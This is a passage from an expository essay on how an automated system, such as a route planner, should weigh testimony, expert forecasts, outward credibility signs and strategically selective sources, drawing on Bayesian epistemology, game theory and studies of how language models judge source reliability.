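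Earman draws a general conclusion from the urn. For any witness who might lie or misperceive, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word. But as long as a story's prior is above zero, a reliable enough witness could make it probable. A designer who wants a machine that can learn surprising things should therefore not let it give a prior of exactly zero to anything that could happen.

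Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, argues for still more openness to a single report. Hume weighed testimony against uniform experience, but most of that experience also reaches people as testimony, as does nearly all of it for a machine that learns from text. In Palonen's model, a machine has many reports of a common event and one report of an uncommon event, and must estimate both how rare the uncommon event is and how often reports are wrong. Many reports of the common event are evidence that the uncommon event is rare, but they are equally evidence that errors are rare. As these reports accumulate, the machine's belief in the one report of the uncommon event approaches 50 percent. If there are also three known false reports of the uncommon event, that belief falls to roughly 20 percent.

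The result depends on Palonen's assumption that a witness is as likely to mistake the common event for the uncommon one as the reverse. A clerk who writes "open" every day without looking would also produce a long run of agreeing reports, but they wouldn't show how reliable the clerk's "closed" was. Price also thought that marvels tempt people to deceive. The 50 percent figure is reasonable only where nothing makes the unusual report easier to get wrong than the ordinary ones.

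### Adopting a source's own probability

Some sources give a probability instead of a plain claim. A weather service might put the chance that wind will close the bridge tonight at 30 percent, and the simplest thing the planner can do is adopt that number. Haim Gaifman's theory of expert functions, from 1988, describes when this is right. A source is an expert for the machine if, for every claim *q* and every number *x*,

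P(*q*, given that the source's probability for *q* is *x*) = *x*

The machine's own prior doesn't affect its updated probability, because the service has already accounted for how often wind closes the bridge. Before the forecast arrives, the machine's probability should be the average of the forecasts it expects. If it thinks the service is equally likely to announce 10 percent or 30 percent, it should start at 20 percent.

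*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) groups this condition with others of the same form under the name Reflection. It shows that the condition fails for modest experts, who are not certain that theirs are the opinions to defer to. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) explains that in Gaifman's own model, the states without this problem are those where the expert is certain that its own probabilities are the right ones.

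Suppose the planner wants to defer to the better of two weather services, North and South, and thinks each equally likely to be the better one. If North is better, North assigns a probability of 90 percent to being the better service, and if South is better, South assigns 80 percent to being the better service. The planner then learns that the better service's probabilities are North's. Reflection requires the planner to adopt North's figure of 90 percent for the claim that North is better. But the planner has just learned that this claim is true, so it should assign the claim a probability of 100 percent.

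A popular repair, New Reflection, has the machine adopt the opinion the expert would hold after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this permits deference to sources that are reliably wrong. Suppose the better of two services, whichever it is, gives itself only a 20 percent chance of being better. If it learned that it was the better one, it would be certain of that, so New Reflection is satisfied. Yet if the planner let that service choose which of the two to bet on as the better one, it would choose the other service and lose every time.

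Their own condition, total trust, lies in between. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

E(*X*, given that the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*

where E is the machine's own estimate. If all the machine learns is that the expert expects at least five inches of snow, it should expect at least five inches too. The services that give themselves 90 and 80 percent pass this test, and the ones that give themselves 20 percent fail it.

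Dorst and colleagues prove that a machine totally trusts an expert exactly when, for every possible decision, it expects the expert's probabilities to guide the choice at least as well as its own. This is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on every reasonable measure. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives another proof of the link to accuracy. The condition has to cover quantities as well as single claims. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, an agent defers properly on every single claim, even conditional on other claims. It then faces a gamble that pays 29 in one possible situation and loses 3 or 13 in the other two. Every candidate expert would take the gamble, but the agent expects to lose 0.26 by taking it.

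A machine can trust its own future opinions in a similar way. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves a version of this for a system that assigns probabilities to logical statements. Roughly, the system's present probability for a statement, given that its later probability will exceed some threshold, is at least about that threshold. The threshold has to be slightly blurred, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls the version with a sharp cutoff "false and undesirable."

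Most real deference is limited to certain questions. A planner might defer to a weather service about wind but not about road repairs. Dorst and colleagues found that, with this limit, a machine can totally trust an expert without adopting its numbers, even if the expert has no doubts about itself. Suppose a service gives the bridge a 10 percent chance of closing on half of nights and a 90 percent chance on the other half, but the bridge closes on 5 percent of nights after the lower forecast and 95 percent after the higher one. A planner that starts at 50 percent would do better to let the service decide than to decide alone, and better still to correct the forecasts to 5 and 95 percent and decide for itself. So the planner should copy a forecast unchanged only if the bridge closes about as often as such forecasts predict and the planner knows nothing relevant that the service doesn't.

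### Evidence the source lacks

Suppose the bridge is closed one evening in twenty, and the weather service uses its wind readings to estimate a 20 percent chance that it is closed now. The planner also detects that two of its trucks have stopped near the bridge, which is eight times as likely when the bridge is closed as when it is open. From the trucks and the base rate alone, the planner would estimate about a 30 percent chance of closure. If it adopts the service's 20 percent, it discards the evidence from the trucks.

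The planner should take the service's 20 percent as its prior, which is odds of 1 to 4, and multiply those odds by the trucks' ratio of 8. The result is odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Both original figures were 30 percent or lower because each left out half of the evidence. Averaging them gives 25 percent, which is also wrong.

This calculation assumes that the stopped trucks add information beyond the wind readings. But drivers may stop in high wind even when the bridge is open. If, on a night this windy, stopped trucks are only three times as likely when the bridge is closed as when it is open, the probability of a closure drops to 43 percent. If the service has already counted the trucks using traffic data it buys, the probability stays at the original 20 percent. The right belief could therefore lie anywhere from 20 to 67 percent, depending on what went into the forecast, which the planner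 can't tell from the forecast alone. If the service takes questions, the planner should send it the trucks' positions and ask for a new figure.

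## Judging a source by its outward signs

When a machine first encounters a source, it has to estimate the source's competence and honesty from what it can see, such as the writer's title, the page's address or the quality of the argument. This is hardest when two sources disagree about something the machine can't settle itself. Suppose the route planner wants to send 40-ton trucks over an old bridge. The county's engineer writes that the bridge will carry them, but an engineer working for a residents' group disagrees.

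The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two such people while remaining a novice. A default right to trust, like Burge's, doesn't help. The planner may be entitled to believe either engineer taken alone, but it can't believe both, so it needs evidence that favors one of them. Goldman lists five kinds:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views;
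- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

### What a machine can get, and what a faker can supply

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into exoteric ones, which a novice can check, and esoteric ones, which only an expert can. In a dispute over a bridge, a novice could check that inspectors closed one lane in March, but not that the steel has lost a fifth of its fatigue strength. Since most of the premises that matter are esoteric, a novice can seldom accept a conclusion by following the argument itself, but can still observe how the experts respond to each other. If one engineer answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the best explanation may be that the first knows more.

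Goldman considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanor is least trustworthy where people pay a lot for it, as in court.

A language model has read engineering textbooks, so it can follow more of the argument than most human novices. It should give polish even less weight than they should, because anyone can now have a program write a confident reply to every objection for a few cents. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, notes that such prose reads as trustworthy whether or not it is. Whether a source leaves objections unanswered is a better sign than polish, but only if an opponent chose the objections, because whoever writes a web page can raise the easy ones and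 leave out a hard one.

Credentials are easy for a machine to find and easy to fake, since anyone can type "licensed structural engineer" under a name. The planner can look the name up in the licensing board's register, but it must then make sure that the person in the register wrote the page. Even a genuine credential depends on the judgment of the people who grant it. Goldman points out that certifiers pass trainees who have learned the methods and beliefs that the certifiers consider fundamental. A credential is therefore a kind of agreement among experts, and it doesn't help if the whole field is mistaken.

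The other three kinds of evidence each have a weakness. A machine can collect other experts' opinions in seconds, but opinions copied from one person add no evidence beyond that person's opinion. It can learn who pays an expert only if somebody has disclosed it. Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. They are hard to fake, but a new source has none.

Goldman called his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom." *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether a novice can reliably reach a better justified judgment by assessing the testifiers. The alternative it describes is to assess the issue oneself. It notes that Goldman and his successors had good reason to avoid this, because experts' training gives them a large advantage. A machine that can do arithmetic and has read widely is better placed than a novice to try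 this, at least for parts of an argument.

### Vigilance toward the source and the content

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) makes a similar division between two ways people guard against misinformation. They are vigilant toward the source, judging whether the speaker is competent and means well, and toward the content, judging whether the claim is believable whoever makes it.

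Like Fricker, Sperber and colleagues tie trust in a source to the topic and the occasion. For example, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, and people often settle for a general impression instead. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that the impression forms quickly, but not that it is accurate. Sperber and colleagues accept the evidence that people are poor at spotting lies, even those of three-year-olds. But they don't conclude that people are gullible, because watching for signs of lying is only one of several ways to be vigilant.

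Hearers can also judge a source by the content of its claims. Some claims are believable from anyone, such as a valid proof, or "I can say a few words in French" spoken in French. Others are unbelievable from anyone, such as "I am mute" spoken aloud. Most fall in between, and hearers have to compare them with their own beliefs. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil.

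On their account, people notice such clashes mostly as a by-product of understanding what they hear, which brings only a few related beliefs to mind. This check therefore takes little effort, but it misses any conflict with their other beliefs. A machine could search much more of what it knows, but that would take more computation.

Checking a claim's content works even when the source is anonymous, which is a large advantage on the web. But it only works if the machine already has relevant information. If a page falsely reports that an ordinary bridge is closed this morning, nothing in the claim looks wrong, and the machine can only judge the claim by its source.

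### Impossible statistics in a workplace thread

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether language models check content while weighing several sources. In over a million trials, a model read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, then gave its own estimate. The sources were a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party. The threads covered how many customers a company keeps, how much an advertising campaign earns, and how common a disease is.

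Only the analyst's presentation changed. The analyst gave either a bare number, a sensible description of a method, or a description in technical jargon that didn't suit the question. The sensible description came with valid statistics, with impossible ones or with none, and the jargon came with or without statistics. Each subject had its own flaw:

- For customers, the analyst had a sample of 2,400 and gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent. The usual formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 1.7 percentage points either way. A margin of 0.03 points would take a sample of about eight million.
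- For advertising, the analyst ran a test in 14 regions and reported a p-value, the probability of getting so strong a result by chance, of 0.00003. The method compares the actual split of the regions into two groups of seven with every possible split. There are 3,432 of those, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.
- For disease, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater readings and clinical cases. Measurement error should hold it to about 0.75, and the highest published figure is about 0.87. This is better described as very implausible than as impossible.

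The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model's estimate moved toward the analyst:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

A model that follows the other sources scores 0, and one that adopts the analyst's figure scores 1.

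When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a bare number or unsuitable jargon had little influence on the models. A sensible method moved them most of the way to the analyst's figure. Valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics had about 74 percent of that additional effect. Pradhan and Goley also asked the models to name the most credible source, and the answers showed that the models weren't just drifting toward a precise figure. They chose the analyst 76 to 100 percent of the time when the statistics were impossible, compared with 7 to 36 percent when the analyst gave a bare number.

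Most of the models could spot most of the flaws when they reviewed the analyst's message alone. A review counted as a success only if it named the specific flaw. The models identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time. Five of the six identified the correlation at least 75 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20 percent of the time. No model identified the advertising flaw more than 23 percent of the time, and two never did. Pradhan and Goley say the models have an ability they fail to use. That fits the customer threads well, but in the advertising threads the models mostly lacked the ability. Every model also criticized every valid claim.

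The 74 percent figure is an average across subjects, and the results differed between them. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence. In the customer threads, the analyst's share with Opus 4.5 was 60 percent without statistics, 60 percent with impossible ones and 72 percent with valid ones. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. In these threads, where the impossible interval was easiest to spot, it didn't raise the analyst's influence on the three models, but it didn't lower it either. It should have lowered it, because an analyst who reports such an interval has either miscalculated or made it up, which casts doubt on the rest of the message.

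In one thread, the other sources put customer retention at about 82 percent, and the analyst put it at 49 percent. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the analyst's interval "seems unrealistically precise," but it still gave the analysis significant weight and settled on an estimate of 52 to 55 percent. It questioned the interval in 29 percent of the customer retention threads, more often than any other model whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read. In nearly half of the threads where it questioned the interval, it still endorsed the analyst.

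### Telling the models to check

Pradhan and Goley then tried three instructions on threads where the analyst stood alone. One, a general request to think critically, made little difference. Another asked the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. This worked fairly well for Opus 4.5, whose reliance on the analyst fell from 0.67 to 0.43 when the statistics were impossible and only from 0.68 to 0.63 when they were valid. Sonnet 4.5 lost about as much trust in valid statistics as in impossible ones, and the other four models became little or no better at telling them apart.

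The third instruction was a checklist of the exact tests to run. The table gives each model's reliance on the analyst before and after it received the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
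| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket skepticism, because the models that lost trust in impossible statistics also lost trust in valid ones. Their results support a milder conclusion. With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28. But Opus and Sonnet trusted valid statistics much less than before, while Qwen and OLMo trusted impossible ones more. In practice, nobody could write such a checklist without knowing the flaws in advance.

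The two researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo, using one subject for training and another for testing. Guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that separated sensible methods from unsuitable jargon scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo. One that separated valid from impossible numbers scored close to 0.9 when the models read the message alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when they read the whole thread. The classifiers could have missed a more complicated signal. Pradhan and Goley suggest that the cause is the training text, in which published statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model learns the style of sound analysis but gets little practice at finding impossible numbers.

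These results suggest that a standalone machine should review each message separately before combining them. Because the reviews produce so many false alarms, the machine should lower its trust only when a review identifies a specific error that a calculation can confirm.

### Labels and mastheads

Being vigilant about a source should be easier for a language model, since it can usually see the web address. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, checked whether models act on it. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the styles of outlets ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site. Each document had a matching address, except for some rambling, unattributed ones. Because the subjects were invented, no model could already know the answers.

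In the simplest task, the only document that answered the question came from an untrustworthy source. The instructions told the model to ignore such sources and to say "I don't know" if it lacked reliable information. OpenAI's o3 repeated the untrustworthy answer at least 99 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but still repeated 37 percent of the answers from 4chan and 71 percent of those from fan fiction.

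The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In those cases, with 4chan as the unreliable source, o3 gave a wrong answer or no answer at most 3 percent of the time. So o3 could tell the sources apart, but it used the address mainly to choose between conflicting documents. A standalone machine will often have only one source on a question, and then it needs to judge whether that source is good enough.

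In a third task, the models summarized a reliable and an unreliable document. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document with caution. It then drafted a sentence about possible grant programs, and its final summary named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models which reason at length before answering generally did better, although this one seemed to lose track of its warning. Their error rates may not carry over to newer models or to real searches, because they tested models from 2025 and earlier with at most two relevant documents at a time, and the models sometimes suspected that the facts were invented.

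Models can also appear to judge sources well while using different criteria from the experts. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and compared their ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news outlets. The models identified 85 to 97 percent of the sites NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini rated a third of them unreliable. All three models made this mistake substantially more often with right-leaning outlets than with centrist or left-leaning ones.

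NewsGuard's staff check things like whether an outlet corrects its errors, which a homepage may not show. The models explained their verdicts with terms like "neutral tone" and "sensationalism." These explanations may not reveal what caused a verdict, which may instead reflect the outlet's reputation in the model's training data. But if the verdicts depend heavily on tone, a dishonest outlet can be rated reliable by writing calmly. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru and colleagues extended the comparison to six models and to human judges, and warned of a shift from reasoning by norms toward approximation by patterns.

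In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles to models that read pages as images. They changed only the newspaper's name or logo and asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. In their main model, the odds of "yes" were about 50,000 times higher for The New York Times than for the National Enquirer. The model's ranking of the outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings by the service Media Bias/Fact Check, but with only eight outlets, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The model also rated the Daily Mail too highly.

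Liao and Cao found that, across seven models, an outlet's name, logo or web address could outweigh the evidence in the article, while a named author or the page layout could not. Their question was about the news source, so the outlet's identity was a sensible basis for answering it, though they present its influence as a failure of reliability. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have been a better test. Their evidence does show that the models associate mastheads with roughly accurate reputations, but relying on a masthead is risky because anyone can paste one into an image.

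### Signs that are hard to copy

Outward signs can be useful even though anyone who wants a machine's trust can copy them. A sign loses its value only if unreliable sources show it as often as reliable ones do, which would make its likelihood ratio 1.

Suppose 95 percent of genuine road department pages carry the county seal, and so do 60 percent of fake ones. The seal then favors a genuine page by only 1.6 to 1. A missing seal is more informative, because 5 percent of genuine pages and 40 percent of fakes lack one, which favors a fake by 8 to 1. A sign that takes seconds to copy can therefore still help identify fakes, because some fakers don't copy it.

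Suppose that 90 percent of genuine pages are at a web address that only government bodies can register, and that 1 percent of fakes are, because somebody broke into a county's account. A genuine page is then 90 times as likely as a fake to have such an address. The department can easily show either sign, whereas a faker can easily copy the seal but has to commit a crime to use the address. A sign is informative to the extent that it is harder to show falsely than truly. Expense alone doesn't make a sign informative. A handsome website costs an honest firm as much as a dishonest one, so it mainly shows that the owner had money.

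A sign is also reliable only if faking it costs more than the faker would gain. If a ferry company earns $5 for each truck it diverts, and faking a government page costs $10,000, the company profits only if it diverts more than 2,000 trucks. One small haulier's planner would never send that many. But if fifty hauliers use the same planner and each sends 300 trucks, the company would earn $75,000. A sign that is safe for one machine to rely on can therefore become unsafe when many machines rely on it.

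Institutions can make signs riskier to fake. Sperber and colleagues describe professions that certify their members and punish people who falsely claim certification. They also note that a source which deals with the same people repeatedly can lose more from a damaged reputation than it gains from a lie. This is part of why a newspaper's name is a reason to trust a story on the newspaper's own site, since the paper loses readers if the story is false. A stranger who sends a screenshot with the same name on it risks nothing of their own. A machine should therefore give the name much more weight if it fetched the page itself from the newspaper's address.

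An honest analyst produces consistent statistics with almost no extra effort, because they come out of the data. A forger has to work them out, but a competent one can do so in minutes. Suppose 1 percent of honest analyses contain an impossible figure by accident, and 20 percent of fabricated ones contain one through carelessness. Finding such a figure then favors fabrication by 20 to 1, while finding none favors honesty by 99 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. A machine should therefore trust an analyst much less after finding an impossible figure, but only slightly more after finding none.

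## Sources with motives and selective reporting

A government web address is good evidence that the road department wrote a page, but a genuine author may still want readers to believe something untrue. The dispatcher who says "closed" one day in five regardless of the road's condition is easy to handle, because the machine can account for a fixed habit in the likelihood ratio. A cleverer source changes what it says according to how the machine interprets its reports. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows that there are limits on what such a source can convey.

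### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the two sides want somewhat different things. In the simplest version of their model, the source knows a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver picks an answer. The receiver's loss is the square of the distance between the answer and the true number. The source's loss is the square of the distance between the answer and a point *b* above the true number, so the source wants the answer to be too high by *b*.

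Suppose tomorrow's delay at a bridge could be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. A depot manager knows the delay and hates late trucks, so the manager wants the route planner to allow six minutes more than the actual delay. In the model's units, *b* is 0.1. If the planner took every figure at face value, a manager expecting 30 minutes would say 36. If the planner corrected for this by subtracting six, the manager would add twelve. The manager always gains by adding a little more than the planner subtracts, so the planner can't rely on the manager for an exact figure.

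A vaguer message can. Let the manager say only "short" or "long," with the boundary at *t*. The planner's best answer is the middle of the range it has heard, which is *t*/2 or (1 + *t*)/2. The boundary holds if a manager whose delay is exactly *t* doesn't care which answer the planner gives, which means that the answer this manager wants lies halfway between the two:

*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], so *t* = ½ − 2*b*

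With *b* at 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, or 18 minutes. The planner allows 9 minutes after "short" and 39 after "long." A manager expecting 17 minutes wants an allowance of 23. That is closer to 9 than to 39, so the manager has no reason to lie.

This is the most the manager can convey. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. When *b* is 0.1, three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, but only 1 is available. When *b* is 0.01, seven intervals fit. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the boundary falls to zero and the source can say nothing useful. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof of the general theorem, but the theorem still holds.

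Even a message of just "short" or "long" helps the planner, cutting the typical error from about 17 minutes to about 11. The manager would be even better off if forced to be honest, because the planner's errors hurt both of them. But if the planner ignores the manager's messages, the manager has no reason to make them informative, and the planner is then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this outcome babbling, and it is always possible.

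A ferry company that wants the planner's estimate of the bridge delay to be as high as possible, whatever the actual delay, can't convey anything about the delay by cheap talk. Such a source may still be believable when it compares two things. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants to sell one of them and doesn't care which. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong one. But this result is fragile, because a seller with even a slight private preference for selling one of the goods would name that one.

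Language models that play the source mostly report the true number plus their bias, rather than the intervals the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, told eight models the true number, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. With *b* at 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports fell within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias. The exaggeration gained the models nothing, because a receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number. The receiver can't make this correction without knowing the bias.

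Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. But when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the theory allows, the models that reason before answering stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. These models can evidently be strategically vague, so a machine that takes their advice shouldn't assume they will stay so transparent.

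### Silence about what a source could prove

Some sources can prove what they say. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can conceal any fact about a product but can't misreport one, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar analysis the same year.

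Suppose inspectors give ferry companies safety grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each company can publish its certificate or keep quiet. If every company kept quiet, the planner would assume the average grade, 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The average among the silent companies would then be 2, so those with a 3 would publish. That would lower the average to 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish as well. After this process, which economists call unraveling, only companies with a 1 would still be silent, and the planner could infer their grade.

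*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) outlines the exceptions. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed that unraveling can stop early if disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing a certificate costs a company the equivalent of 0.6 of a grade. A company with a 2 would net 1.4 by publishing, so it stays silent if the planner takes silence to mean a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5. If the planner takes silence to mean a 1, the same company publishes, and both outcomes are stable. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost rules out full disclosure only if some sources would do worse by paying it than by admitting to the worst news for free.

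Ronald Dye found a more common exception, in which the receiver doesn't know whether the source has anything to disclose. If inspectors have visited only half of the ferry companies, a company with a 1 or a 2 can hide among those that have no certificate. A company without a certificate then has an expected grade of about 2.6, so companies with a 3 or better still publish, but the planner can no longer tell a dangerous ferry from one that nobody has inspected. The planner could ask the inspectors which companies they visited, so that companies with low grades could no longer pass as uninspected.

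Sources can also withhold good news. Harbaugh and To (2005) studied receivers with some information of their own about the source's quality. Among sources with a given piece of good news, the worst have the most reason to announce it, so announcing it can look bad. The better sources may then prefer to say nothing, and a skeptical machine would be wrong to count their silence against them.

Unraveling also depends on a suspicious receiver. If a planner treats a missing certificate as no information, every below-average company has a reason to hide its grade. To be suspicious in the right direction, the planner has to know which way the source is biased, which is fairly clear for a ferry company but less clear for an anonymous page.

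*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* applies the same logic to the age of information. If certifying the age of an observation costs something, sources certify the age of fresh observations and omit it for sufficiently stale ones. So when a company that sells traffic data doesn't say when it took its readings, the planner should suspect they are old.

### A source that never lies

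A source can mislead by choosing which true things to mention, even if it hides no particular document. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but doesn't have to say everything. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds carry blue stamps more often than empty ones do. A listener who simply updated on each such fact would end up believing whatever the arguer wanted, provided there were enough signs to choose from.

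The standard answer is to update on the fact that this speaker chose to say this, as the listener had to do with the announcements about the die. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a coin that is equally likely to favor heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. The right conclusion depends entirely on how the speaker chose those tosses:

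| How the speaker chose | Probability that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|
| Picked the three tosses in advance and would have reported tails too | 89% |
| Names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head | 6% |

In the last case, the listener can infer that the other seven tosses were tails. In the middle case, the listener learns little from the report, because even a coin that favors tails gives at least three heads in ten tosses about 70 percent of the time.

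A listener's belief should rise as an arguer makes points and drop when the arguer stops. Suppose that half of all boxes hold a diamond, that empty boxes have one, two or three favorable signs, and that full ones have two, three or four, with each number equally likely. The arguer lists every sign, one at a time. The first changes nothing, because every box has at least one. The second raises the probability of a diamond to 60 percent, and the third raises it to 67 percent. If the arguer then stops, the probability falls back to 50 percent, because exactly three signs are as common among empty boxes as among full ones. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky described this pattern and agreed with another commenter that belief can also fall earlier. People usually lead with their best points, so a weak opening suggests that the rest are no better.

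Discarding everything an interested source says would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" can become an excuse for ignoring any unwelcome fact. Someone who already knows the best arguments on both sides has no reason to imagine more hidden ones, and for that person the blue stamp still counts as evidence. Selective reporting is most dangerous when a listener hears only one side of an unfamiliar question. A machine can often reduce this danger by looking for a source with the opposite motive. If the ferry company's page lists five accidents on the bridge, the toll operator's page may give the number of crossings.

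### Why the right update can be impossible to compute

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of rational agents, argued that a listener who models how a speaker chooses what to say can end up with beliefs that are impossible to compute, even when the speaker is simple enough for the listener to predict each next remark. Demski's claim is that no listener can have all of the following:

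- a rich hypothesis space, meaning that for any list of statements a computer program could produce, the listener gives some probability to the speaker's producing it;
- belief in the speaker's honesty, meaning that the probability of a statement, given that the speaker claims it, is 1;
- minimally consistent beliefs, meaning that the probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1;
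- computable beliefs, meaning that a program could calculate the listener's probabilities.

The speaker is honest in the same sense as the clever arguer, who leaves things out but says nothing false. The consistency condition is also mild, since it doesn't require the listener to see everything that follows from its beliefs.

The proof sketch uses a speaker who recites theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

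1. A program can list every theorem by working through all possible proofs. A listener with a rich hypothesis space therefore gives some probability to the speaker's doing exactly this.
2. If the speaker does so, each remark fits the hypothesis while its rivals fail. After finitely many remarks, the listener's confidence in it passes 50 percent. Say it reaches 60.
3. On this hypothesis, every theorem turns up sooner or later. So for any theorem, including one that nobody has yet proved, the listener is at least 60 percent sure that the speaker will claim it.
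4. Since the listener believes whatever the speaker claims, it must already be at least 60 percent sure of the theorem itself.
5. If the axioms refute a statement, its negation is a theorem, so the statement itself can have a probability of at most 40 percent.
6. A program that could calculate the listener's probabilities could therefore separate all the theorems from all the refutable statements. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

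Demski labels the result a theorem or conjecture, since the argument is informal.

Demski argues that the problem remains even if no real speaker is perfectly honest, because the listener only has to give perfect honesty some probability above zero. It then can't compute its beliefs on the assumption that the speaker is honest, which is nearly as bad. A listener could avoid this by treating every observation as imperfect and giving perfect honesty zero probability. Demski finds this unappealing but offers no strong argument against it.

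The proof doesn't need perfect honesty, so this escape is narrower than it looks. If the listener thinks each claim would be at least 90 percent likely to be true, then in step 4 it must be at least 54 percent sure of every theorem, and the rest of the proof still holds. To escape the result, the listener has to trust the speaker much less on some claims than on others. That is reasonable for a machine that already sets its trust by topic, but it means giving up the simple rule that an honest speaker can be believed.

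Others may object that the example comes from pure logic, while real sources make claims about things like bridges and ferries. Demski grants that the example is logical but points out that the argument assumes very little about what the statements mean. It would work equally well with claims about what various computers will eventually print.

One could also object that the trouble comes from asking the listener to foresee everything a speaker will ever say, not from dishonesty or selection. Demski answers that the listener can hold a perfect model of the speaker without difficulty, and that the trouble starts only when it must also believe what the speaker claims. In the Bayesian framework, a hypothesis implies all its consequences at once, which leaves no room for consequences the listener has yet to work out. Demski does accept that the result is about the limits of Bayesian learning,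 and that filtered evidence was only where the problem first came up.

A real machine must be computable, so it has to relax some other requirement. Demski favors hypotheses that predict only some things, much as logical induction does. A planner can still do the coin calculation, where the speaker follows one of three known rules, but these limits mean that no designer can build a machine that responds perfectly to every possible way of selecting which truths to report.

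### How language models treat interested sources

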